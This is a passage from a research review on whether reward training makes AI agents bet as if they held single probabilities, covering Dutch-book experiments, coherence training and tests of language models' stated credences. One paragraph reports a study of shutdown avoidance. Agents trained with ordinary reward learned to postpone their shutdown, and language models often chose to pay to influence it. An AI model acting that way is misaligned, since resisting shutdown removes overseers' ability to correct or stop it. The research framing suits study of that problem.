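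Simulated customers seem even less likely to act as bookies. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), trained sellers negotiate for up to 12 rounds with a buyer that is "a frozen prompted model with no reward". This buyer can bargain hard, but it doesn't learn between episodes which series of offers would exploit the seller.

Liu, Chen and colleagues likewise kept the seller's policy fixed while the buyer learned. They report that existing models playing the buyer often give in within the first few turns, reveal their price limits or exceed their budgets. A competent seller can profit from all of these behaviors without knowing anything about the buyer's probabilities.

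### What to divide by

Even if somebody counted exploitable sequences, their rate would depend on whether it was calculated per task or per environment. Barber and Denain report that one copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has the following 10,000 tasks.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environments | Decisions per attempt |
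|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Repository repair | 3,000 | 3,000 | 40 |
| Shopping and spreadsheets | 900 | 3 | 20 |
| Market making | 100 | 1 | 200 |

Suppose also that each attempt at a market-making task contains two pairs of offsetting trades, and that no other task contains any. The same training set then has several different rates:

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
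| Tasks with a pair | 1% |
| Episodes with a pair, at 16 attempts per task | 1% |
| Episodes with a pair, at 64 attempts per market task and 16 per other task | 3.9% |
| Decisions that belong to a pair | 0.24% |
| Environments with a pair | 0.03% |
| Tasks with a pair or a repository search | 31% |

Episodes are the right unit for the earlier calculations, although repeated attempts at one task count for less when they depend on the same fact. A rate per decision helps estimate how many sequences a longer episode would contain. The number of environments is a poor measure of training, because one environment can supply one task or hundreds.

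The rate can also change during training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. If the developer in this example dropped half of the mathematics problems, the share of tasks with a pair would rise from 1% to 1.4%, even though the market-making tasks stayed the same.

Counting searches changes the rate much more. Including every repository repair raises it from 1% to 31%, but most of these repairs would put no pressure on a cautious agent if looking in the wrong place didn't lower the reward. If a tenth of them penalised wrong looks heavily enough to matter, counting only that tenth would give a rate of 4%. Those searches mainly reward looking ahead rather than sharpening, so a survey should report them separately from paired bets.

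## Training experiments: what reward does to responses to uncertainty

Training experiments show what reward does to an agent that faces unknown probabilities, whereas surveys can only suggest where exploitable sequences might occur. The earliest relevant experiments contain no paired bets. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, start from meta-training, in which an agent with a memory plays many related tasks and has to work out during each episode which task it is in. They build on earlier work which found that this produces ambiguity-neutral agents, which treat unknown probabilities exactly as if they were known.

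### Averaging over tasks

For example, suppose a ticket pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and its price varies evenly between 0 and 1. In half of all episodes, the agent knows that the coin is fair. In the other half, the designer draws the coin's chance of heads at random from 0 to 1 and hides it from the agent. Both kinds of ticket win half the time on average, so both are worth 0.5. An agent that pays up to 0.5 for the first kind but only up to 0.4 for the second misses some profitable tickets, which loses it an average of 0.005 per episode of the second kind, or 4% of the 0.125 it could have earned. The loss is small, but reward slowly removes this caution because no episode type in this training set favours it.

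If the agent can watch a few tosses before it buys, reward also trains it to learn from them. Among hidden coins that have landed heads on all three tosses, the next toss lands heads 80% of the time, so the best cutoff is 0.8. The agent ends up betting as if it had applied Bayes' rule to a uniform prior, although it may never represent a prior internally. The designer set that prior by choosing how to draw the coins.

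This is the effect of single bets calculated earlier, extended to agents that learn within an episode. It does not depend on a bookie or an exploitable sequence, but it applies only to situations sampled in training. If a kind of coin never came up in training, every cutoff for it earned the same reward, so the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to be neutral, cautious or bold about it.

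### Teaching an agent to notice novelty

Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted agents that respond to missing knowledge. They first trained 20 agents separately to choose between two urns of ten marbles, where a green marble won 1, a red one lost 1 and a white one paid nothing. One urn held marbles of a single colour, the other held a mixture, and the agents could see inside both. The agents learned to agree on the value of urns with familiar colours. They disagreed about colours they had never seen, because training had given them no rewards from which to learn what those colours were worth.

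Another agent, the top policy, then learned to choose using only the average and the spread of the 20 valuations. Its training urns also contained blue marbles, which the first 20 agents had not seen, and the experimenters set the payoff for blue at −1, 0, 1 or 2. The final test offered a choice between a sure zero and an urn of red, green and yellow marbles. Yellow was new to every agent, and the spread of the valuations grew with the number of yellow marbles. The top policy avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue had paid −1 in training, and sought them out if blue had paid a positive amount. The results were the same when the agents had to discover an urn's contents by drawing marbles over 20 steps.

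A grid-world version gave similar results. The agent moved around a room of 64 tiles, could see two tiles in each direction, and had 80 steps to collect marbles. Agents with good experience of blue marbles collected more of the unfamiliar grey marbles than agents whose experience of blue was bad. The cautious agents also missed a few more green marbles because they had to steer around both red and grey ones.

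Reward can create or remove aversion to the unknown, depending on whether novel things turned out well or badly in training. But this aversion could come from a single credence rather than a set-valued one. An agent with a single credence of 0.9 that unfamiliar marbles lose 1 would also avoid the yellow ones. Ellsberg's experiments with people separate the two explanations by swapping the payoffs of the colours. Someone who avoids an urn of unknown contents because they suspect it holds too few winning marbles should prefer that urn once the losing colour becomes the winning one. People often avoid it both times, like those who choose the cautious pair in Bradley's urn example. None of the five experiments in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* makes this swap.

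The 20 agents somewhat resemble the committee that philosophers use to describe set-valued belief, in that they agree where the evidence has settled a matter and disagree elsewhere. But the disagreement is between networks, so a developer who trains only one network gets a single member of the committee, which may be quite confident about yellow marbles. The caution appeared only because the experimenters trained an ensemble and passed its disagreement to another agent.

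In a separate experiment with known probabilities, Grau-Moya and colleagues shifted the odds of the draws according to the agent's expectations. When the shift lowered the chance of results the agent valued, the agent learned to choose the certain urn most of the time. An environment that shifts the odds against an agent can therefore train it to be cautious, whereas Elga's two bets reward an agent for giving up caution.

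### When reward pays for lucky guesses

Even when the probabilities are clear, reward doesn't always teach an agent to respond well to them. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent lifts cups one at a time to find a red cylinder. If the first two lifts don't reveal it, the cylinder must be under one of the two remaining cups. A guess would be right half the time, and one more lift would show which cup it is under. Lifting another cup is better on average unless the penalty for delay is very large. But a reward for the final answer is the same whether the agent guessed luckily or had evidence for its answer. When Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models with rewards of this kind, using GRPO and PPO, the models were less accurate on average after training than before.

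The alternative reward scores each step against the answers that the evidence still allows, which the simulator can determine. With two cups left, lifting another gets a reward close to 0, while naming a cup gets about −7, whether or not the guess is right. This reward raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1% on average. The share of episodes in which the model answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on the first benchmark, from 0.4% to 12% on the second, and from 36% to 74% on the third.

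Before each action, the models wrote down which answers they still thought possible, for instance "cups 2, 4". When the evidence was insufficient and they had listed more than one cup, the untrained models still committed to one on 3% to 68% of turns. Training reduced this to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The lists didn't become consistently more accurate, so the main change was in whether the models acted on them.

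The evidence in the cup task supports a probability of exactly one half for each cup, so a list of possible cups is not a set-valued credence. But the experiment is still relevant to sharpening. Ordinary reward failed to teach a better series of choices that was available in the task, so we shouldn't assume that training finds every possible gain. Reward can also change how an agent acts without much changing the beliefs it states. An agent that starts to bet as if it had a single probability might still describe its evidence as too vague to support one.

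### A trader that profits from contradictions

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closest to putting a bookie into training. It asks language models for credences and penalises the models when a trader could use their credences to make a guaranteed profit.

It begins with a theorem about next-token training, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose half the authors in a collection of texts assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 70% of the formal passages and 30% of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a credence of 0.7 when asked formally and 0.3 when asked informally. A trader can sell the model a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.7, buy it back for 0.3, and keep 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model won't close the gap, because next-token training scores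 each prediction in its own context and doesn't check whether the model gives the same claim the same credence across contexts.

One objection is that style is evidence about who is writing, so giving a different answer in each style isn't a mistake. Dragonevskiy accepts this for the original texts but replies that a user picks the phrasing of a question freely, so the phrasing isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. That seems right for plain translations of the same question. However, the theorem doesn't cover later training that rewards correct answers. If that training includes both styles, the model's two credences should move towards the same value, at least for facts it can learn.

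Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 600 groups of related claims. The plan was to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit stayed below 0.05 per unit staked in every model. The highest median was 0.024. Further analysis then showed that averaging had hidden large contradictions in some areas. Across two question formats, the trader's profit averaged 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but the median profit was 0.43 on its claims about mountain heights and 0.48 on those about river lengths. This pattern needs confirming because it was found after the fact. It suggests that contradictions cluster where a model lacks knowledge, which is also where one would expect a set-valued credence.

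In the training experiments, the model's training loss included the trader's profit. If the model gives a claim credence p and its negation credence n, the trader makes |p + n − 1|/2 per unit staked. If the model gives the same claim credences p₁ and p₂ in two formats, the trader makes |p₁ − p₂|/2. The model therefore gets a correction from every contradiction it is shown. A policy gradient provides much less information to an agent that refuses both rain bets, because that agent learns nothing until it happens to accept one.

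The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on claims it hadn't trained on. "Facts" means ordinary training towards the correct answers to factual questions.

| Training | Median profit on negations | Mean profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.099 |
| First experiment: facts only | 0.331 | 0.094 |
| First experiment: facts and trader | 0.003 | 0.043 |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
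| Follow-up: facts and calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Second experiment: facts, calibration term and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

In the first experiment, training with the trader cut the profit on negations by a factor of about a hundred, but two of the four runs achieved this with credences that no longer tracked the truth. A model can avoid losing to the trader by assigning 0.5 to everything, or by giving extreme credences that are consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts. Dragonevskiy found both kinds of collapse.

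The second experiment added a calibration term, based on the model's Brier score on claims whose truth is known. It also reduced the weight on the trader's profit from 1 to 0.3 and kept the best version of the model from each run. Eight of ten runs met the standard for stability, and accuracy on facts was 85%, compared with 83% without the trader. Four runs with the weight back at 1 also stayed accurate, so the lower weight wasn't essential. Keeping the best version may have helped, as well as the calibration term.

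A later test removed the trader and kept the calibration term. Across formats, the calibration term had no effect by itself, so the improvement there came from the trader. On negations, it cut the profit by a factor of 2.4, because teaching a model that a claim is true also teaches it that the negation is false.

Training on facts alone didn't make the models more coherent. The profit on negations rose slightly, although in the second experiment the rise was well within the variation between runs. The profit on chains of comparisons ("A is older than B, B is older than C") rose more clearly, from about 0.004 to 0.020. Including the trader in training prevented this rise, even though the trader never traded on such chains. These experiments used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, so the result is only suggestive, but it is evidence against the idea that getting better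 at a task automatically makes a model more coherent.

In the earlier experiments, the trader was a formula that calculated the best trade on pairs Dragonevskiy had chosen. In another experiment, the trader was a small neural network that had to find the four exploitable pairs itself, mixed in with four decoys. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the exploitable pairs, up from about 50%, and it made the model about as consistent as the formula had.

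The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, where it halved the profit across formats. It was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed. Four short follow-up runs, with either a smaller weight on the trader or a larger weight on calibration, all stayed accurate.

The larger Qwen model also gave credences near 0 or 1 on almost every type of item, a problem that the original measurements had obscured. A model that assigns 0.99 to a claim and 0.01 to its negation gives the trader no guaranteed profit, even if it has no basis for either number. Some of the model's apparent coherence therefore came from overconfidence. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer, responded more sensibly and was much less confident about invented people and places than about real ones.

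### What the trader would do to a range

All of these experiments penalise single numbers that contradict each other, but a set-valued credence need not involve a contradiction. Suppose an agent's range for a claim is 0.3 to 0.7, so its range for the negation is also 0.3 to 0.7. It will buy a ticket on either one for at most 0.3 and sell one for at least 0.7. A trader cannot profit by selling the agent both tickets, because the trader would receive at most 0.6 and owe 1. Nor can it profit by buying both, because it would pay at least 1.4 and receive 1.

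Dragonevskiy cites the general condition that ranges avoid a sure loss whenever at least one coherent set of probabilities fits inside them. A range from 0 to 1 for every claim always meets this condition. If a model could quote ranges, it could escape the trader by widening them, so pressure from a bookie might make its beliefs less sharp. Elga's agent wouldn't be penalized for refusing both bets on rain either, because the trader doesn't collect the gain the agent misses. To train against such refusals, the training loss would need another term for sure gains the model turns down.

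Dragonevskiy proposes training models to quote ranges, though the experiments so far have trained them to quote only single numbers. Scoring rules would narrow the ranges, and a further set of bets would penalize precision that the evidence doesn't support. He conjectures that the width would settle at a level that matches the evidence.

The trader could still cause sharpening in a model that has to name one number. If the evidence is vague, such a model may waver, as Mahtani thinks people do, and give 0.6 in one format and 0.4 in another. The penalty then trains it to give the same number each time. This would not show whether the model also bets that way when nobody asks it for a number.

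### Environments that favour a range

Programmers can also write a set-valued belief directly into an agent and test how well it performs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests such an agent on two problems in which it repeatedly picks one of two arms.

In the first problem, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities at every step, so past results don't help predict future ones. The worst-case agent always picks arm 2, and the rival agent always picks arm 1. The worst-case agent's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible policy, is at most 0.3 per step, while the rival's can reach 0.5. But the rival picks arm 1 only because the experimenters gave it a prior that favours that arm. The paper acknowledges that an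 agent with a uniform prior would also have picked arm 2.

The second problem is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In risky worlds, each pull of the better arm also has a chance of losing 1,000 (about 1%, judging by the reported regrets). The set-valued agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worse case. The rival agent starts with a single probability that it is in one.

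| Share of worlds that are risky | Rival's initial credence in a risky world | Median regret, set-valued agent | Median regret, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

The set-valued agent does far better when the rival's estimate of the danger is badly wrong. When the estimate is right, the agents either tie or the set-valued agent does much worse, because it keeps pulling the lower-reward arm in safe worlds. The rival's losses in rare disasters don't offset this on average. If 1% of worlds are risky, losing the full 960 in every one of them would add less than 10 to the rival's average regret.

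Training by reward would mostly put an agent in the rows where the rival is right, because the agent learns from its rewards how often its training worlds are risky. It can also learn to be careful while using a single credence. The arm that is better in a safe world gains 0.4 more per pull than the other there, but loses about 9.6 in a risky world, so avoiding it is better on average once the chance of a risky world is above 4% (ignoring what the agent learns from early pulls). The set-valued agent's advantage appears only after training, when an agent moves from mostly safe worlds to more dangerous ones, so the training reward can't select for it. The experiment shows that an environment can favour a range of probabilities, but it doesn't show that gradient training would produce one, because programmers built this agent's decision rule and only its estimates changed with experience.

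Theoretical results are similar. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study learners whose every hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, from which an adversary picks one each round. For one family of such problems, they give an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time and whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Several slightly more general versions are computationally intractable. However, they measure regret against the most that an agent could guarantee itself, not against the best arm. For the two arms above, this benchmark would be 0.4 per step, and always picking arm 2 would count as perfect play even if arm 1 was yielding 0.7.

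### Rewarding an agent for having no preference

In related experiments, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to create gaps in an agent's preferences. By their definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. They trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid that also has a button for postponing shutdown. They grouped runs into series, divided each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and multiplied the result by λ^(N − (i − 1)/k), where i is the number of the current run in the series, N is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, and k is how many lengths are available. With λ = 0.9, two lengths and three long runs so far, a fourth long run earns 0.85 times the usual reward and a short one earns 1.17 times.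 The agent can't tell which run of the series it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to pick each length half the time and collect as many coins as it can in either case. The trained agents came close to this, while agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time.

Ordinary reward gave these agents a firm preference for long runs, and a special reward was needed to keep a gap in their preferences. When Cullen and colleagues applied the same idea to two language models, the share of prompts on which paying to influence shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. Thorstad points out that an agent with such a gap can miss many coins. If it presses the button only half the time, it misses more coins as the number the button gives access to grows. The more it missed, the more strongly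 an ordinary reward would train it to close the gap.

### An experiment with paired bets

None of these experiments varies how often exploitable sequences occur while holding everything else fixed. Dragonevskiy compared two weights on the trader's profit, which changes how heavily each contradiction counts but not how many the model encounters. The trap experiment varied the share of risky worlds, but its agents' decision rules were fixed in advance.

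A suitable experiment could offer one of Elga's type A bets and one of his type B bets in every episode. In some episodes both bets would concern the same fact, so accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5. In the rest they would concern two unrelated facts that are equally likely to be true. The experimenter would vary only the share of episodes in which both bets concern the same fact, say from 0 to 1%, 10% and 100%, and keep the number of offers, the size of the payoffs and the length of the episodes the same.

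The earlier calculation implies that if rewards add up, the average push towards accepting each bet is the same whether or not the two bets form a pair. More pairs should then make learning faster, because a sure gain carries no noise, but shouldn't change what the agent eventually learns. If the agent instead passes only with a total of at least 5, the share of pairs should also affect the final policy. A result that contradicted the prediction for additive rewards would mean that sure gains affect training in a way that the average reward doesn't capture.

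The agents would have to start out reluctant to bet on vague evidence, or reward would have no reluctance to remove. The top policies that had learned to avoid unfamiliar marbles might be a good starting point. The kinds of facts should also keep changing, so that the agents can't just learn how often one kind of claim is true.

After training, the experimenter would offer bets about a new kind of fact: A alone, B alone, or both in either order. An agent that refuses each bet when it is offered alone but accepts both when both are offered has learned to plan without sharpening.

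## Measurements of trained language models: what incoherence remains

Researchers can try to infer how often training punished exploitable betting by testing language models that companies have already trained. If training often punished it, the models should show little of it, so a lot of remaining incoherence would suggest that training rarely did. Several studies from 2026 do find incoherence, but most of them measure the probabilities that models state rather than the bets they make, and it is hard to infer what the training contained from either.

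### Guaranteed profits against stated probabilities

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast stock returns. They drew 50 dates and two stocks for each date, giving 100 "stock-days", and showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be built from these ranges, such as "in the lowest range" or "in either of the middle two". In the basic version, they asked each question in a fresh session with no access to the other answers. Across all variations, they made 365,100 requests, 345,500 of them to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights.

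Andrews and Sarkar then treated the stated probabilities as prices. A trader can buy or sell tickets on any of the events at these prices, with stakes that add up to at most 1. A linear program finds the stakes that maximise the trader's worst-case profit. If this profit is positive, the trader has a Dutch book. The profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent, because to make them coherent, at least one of them must change by that much, and none needs to change by more.

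In one example, three of the answers contradict each other. Here z is the next day's return divided by the standard deviation of the past 60 daily returns.

| Event | Stated probability | Trader's position |
|---|---|---|
| z between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| z between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| z between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket |

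The first two events together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The trader buys tickets on the first two events for a third of 0.7833 and sells a ticket on the third for a third of 0.8167. Whatever the first two tickets pay out, the trader owes the same amount on the third, so the trader is certain to keep 0.0334/3, or about 0.0111. Raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

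Mean profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference. Rounding can't explain even the lowest figure, because the models gave four decimal places and rounding to that precision produces a profit of at most 0.00005. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). The newer models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B.

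A small profit like GPT-OSS-120B's would be hard for training to remove, even if training constantly scored forecasts. If a trader can guarantee a profit of x against a set of answers, the guaranteed improvement in average Brier score from making those answers coherent is at most x². For a profit of 0.2 that is 0.04, which is large compared with the differences between models. For a profit of 0.002 it is 0.000004. The incoherence that remains in the best models is therefore very weak evidence of how often training penalized it, while a profit as large as Mistral's is more informative.

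Profits rose when the questions had more logical connections. In one variation, the model saw the returns of two stocks and also gave probabilities for joint events, such as both stocks landing in their lowest range. Adding the joint events raised the mean profit by 0.00244, more than the profit in the basic version. Extra questions can only raise this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly they were linked. Profits were higher for the tightly linked sets, by 0.00097 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

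Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a note in which the person asking said, for example, that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes raised the profit significantly. The worst were a note that expressed optimism about the stock and one from a self-described novice who had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some notes increased incoherence about tenfold. Useful information could also raise the profit, as a news headline about the company did, but a count of how often past returns had fallen into each range lowered it.

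GPT-OSS-120B was also less coherent about the distant future. For returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profit was 0.0070 to 0.0080, between three and four times the basic figure. The prompts also differed in other ways, but the result fits Dragonevskiy's finding that contradictions cluster in areas where a model knows little.

### One conversation or several

When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions in a single prompt, its incoherence almost vanished, and what was left was about what rounding would produce.

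Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much the same with questions about future events, such as whether a film will get a rating of 95% or higher. They tested three rules: 

- two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability;
- the probabilities of exclusive events that cover every possibility should add up to 1;
- an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it.

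Each rule had ten scenarios. When the questions were asked in separate chats, a Dutch book was available in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. It also fell markedly for Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without reasoning.

Exploitable sequences occur within an episode, whereas two separate chats are more like two episodes. A model could have been trained on thousands of exploitable sequences and learned to keep its answers consistent within a conversation, yet still contradict itself between conversations. Scoring separate forecasts or single bets would tend to reduce those contradictions, but only for the kinds of facts that came up in training. The separate-chat results are therefore evidence about how well training covered individual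 questions on stocks or films, but they provide very little evidence about exploitable sequences.

The stronger models do fairly well within a single dialogue, which is the case closer to our question. This may be because training punished contradictions within an episode. But a model that can see its earlier answers could also keep its answers consistent by doing the arithmetic, which it could have learned from ordinary mathematics problems.

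### Beliefs that change over time

A bookie can also exploit an agent whose beliefs are coherent at each moment if the agent updates them incorrectly. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent over time if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data.

For example, suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 60%. Tomorrow it will read a report that it thinks is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. A favourable report would raise its probability to 80%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 20%. The average of these is 50%, so the agent's beliefs are inconsistent over time. Suppose also that it has $110 and will buy or sell anything at the price it considers fair.

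| Trade | Agent's cash afterwards |
|---|---|
| The bookie sells the agent a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, for $60 | $50 |
| The bookie pays the agent $50 for a promise to hand over tomorrow's fair price of that ticket | $100 |
| After the report, the agent hands over $80 or $20, and sells the bookie an identical ticket for the same amount | $100 |

The two tickets now cancel out, so the agent has lost $10, about 9% of its wealth, whatever the report said and whether or not the claim is true. In general, if D is the total variation distance between the current prediction and the expected future one (here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1), the bookie can take a share D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth. Reason and colleagues prove that no set of trades can take more, as long as the agent's cash must always cover the most it could owe on what it has sold. That rule limits the ticket in the example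 to $100.

The proof applies to any agent that trades at its own fair prices, but the paper's experiments use statistical models and small neural networks rather than chatbots. Methods that follow Bayes' rule exactly showed no incoherence. TabPFN, a neural network that predicts from tables of data, was among the most accurate models but clearly departed from coherence, so accuracy doesn't guarantee coherence.

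In another of their experiments, models chose which data to collect next, using two formulas that always agree for a coherent model. For eight approximate models, the formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions. The loss from a disagreement depended mainly on the model's accuracy and was uncorrelated with its incoherence. If that holds more widely, reward would mostly favor accuracy, and would penalize incoherence only where it changes an outcome.

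Filbry and colleagues provide the closest evidence on language models. In a game of Twenty Questions, they checked whether a model's probabilities after several answers matched the result of applying Bayes' rule to the model's own judgements about each answer. In a second task, the model had to identify an invented protein from experiments with known error rates. With reasoning switched off, all five models drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few observations. The probability they gave to the true answer was eventually more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent.

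With reasoning on, the three models that support it improved a lot, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent on the simpler protein task. On a harder version with no exact formula, models identified the need for a simulation but then made up its output. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the ideal agent on this version once it could run code. The same trained model can therefore look badly incoherent or nearly perfect, depending on whether the user turns on reasoning or code access.

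### Whether models act on the numbers they state

These profits don't show whether a model has a set-valued belief. The prompts demand a single number, and a model might give different numbers at different times because it has a range of probabilities or because it has no stable opinion. A model with a wide range that always answered with the same member of its set would show no incoherence, but it could still refuse both of Elga's bets on rain.

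The profits are also hypothetical, because nobody made the models trade at their stated prices. Whether they would depends on how closely their choices follow the probabilities they report. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this with four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked it to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability contained everything the model knew, adding its decision shouldn't improve predictions of the patient's true condition. In all 16 combinations of task and model, it did, so the stated probabilities left something out. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only by 5% or 6% for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Models that did well on this test didn't necessarily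 do well on a test of whether their probabilities were consistent with each other.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability in some form for three of the questions and make a decision for the other 13. For the most capable models, one inferred degree of belief per case was enough to predict most of the answers. A stated probability alone gave over 90% of that predictive power in the best models. Inferring a second number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

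This result is compatible with set-valued beliefs, even though a range has two ends, because every bet in the study paid out only if the event occurred. A worst-case agent accepts such a bet when its lowest probability is high enough, so its bets depend only on the bottom of its range. If the range is about equally wide in every case, one number describes the agent well.

The study includes a comparison that could reveal this kind of caution. Smolin and Wilder put the same decision to the models in three ways: act if the probability is above a third, act given that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or bet at odds of two to one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet, while the strongest models hardly showed this effect. A worst-case agent that states a number from the middle of its range would produce the effect, but so would a risk-averse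 agent with a single credence. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could also offer the opposite bet and some bets on events with known probabilities. An agent with a range would want extra compensation to bet either for or against the uncertain event, but none when the probabilities are known.

Irrelevant context can also change models' choices while barely changing the probabilities they state. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models pictures unrelated to the payoffs before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' stated probabilities barely moved and stayed close to the correct values. A test based only on stated probabilities would not detect this inconsistency.

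### Choices between known and unknown odds

At least one study, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), has offered language models a direct choice between known and unknown probabilities. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and another holds 50 balls in an unspecified mixture. The model picks an urn and wins, say, $30 if a ball drawn from it is red. Most of the small open models chose the known urn nearly every time. The exceptions were one version of Olmo 3 7B, which mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, and Qwen3 8B, which was erratic.

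With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B was close to an expected-value maximiser when it knew the odds, switching sharply from a sure amount to a gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. But its training evidently still left it with a strong preference for the known urn. This preference weakened when Tak and colleagues altered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with sadness, so it isn't entirely fixed.

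People have a similar preference. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites Oechssler and Roomets's review of 39 experiments, in which the median share of people who avoid unknown odds is 59%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the standard experiment tests both colours, whereas only red wins in the example prompt from Tak and colleagues. A model with a single credence might therefore choose the known urn just because it suspects the other holds few red balls.

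This result also shows little about the effect of training, because both urns offer the same prize. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in red is indifferent between them and loses nothing on average by always choosing the known urn, so reward would never remove that habit. A better test would raise the prize on the unknown urn. If the known urn pays $30, an agent with a credence of 0.5 switches as soon as the other prize is above $30, while a worst-case agent whose lowest probability for red is 0.4 switches only above $37.50. Running this test with each colour as the winner would show whether the model gives up expected reward to avoid unknown odds.

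Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose among urn gambles. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, which describes the GPT-4o part, lists 30 gambles: eight with exact counts of each colour, 12 with partial limits such as "at least" or "at most", and ten that are more ambiguous. Helzner estimated how strongly the models' choices depended on expected utility, and how this changed with sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). He warns that the method doesn't test for ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event. He also notes that the framework can't accommodate theories like Levi's, which allow two options to be incomparable. An agent that chose arbitrarily between gambles it couldn't rank would probably appear less sensitive to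 expected utility, much like a careless agent with a single probability for each event.

None of these studies offers a model two opposed bets on the same poorly understood fact, as Elga's argument does.

### From behaviour back to training

Even if we ignore these difficulties and accept that trained models remain quite incoherent, rare punishment in training is only one of several possible explanations.

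Random noise is the simplest alternative explanation, but it accounts for little of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, and averaging its answers made them only slightly more coherent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) also finds that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when they get the same question several times. However, models with additional training on a narrow task often did contradict themselves on topics such as introspection and AI safety. Incoherence in a finished model may therefore come only from a short final stage of training, after the main training had made the model coherent.

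Sensitivity to wording is a more serious alternative explanation, given the effects of coffee and phone batteries. Limited capacity is also a more serious one, because reasoning, code and seeing all the questions together each reduce incoherence without further training. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, so part of the hundredfold difference between models might come from how much they reasoned before answering.

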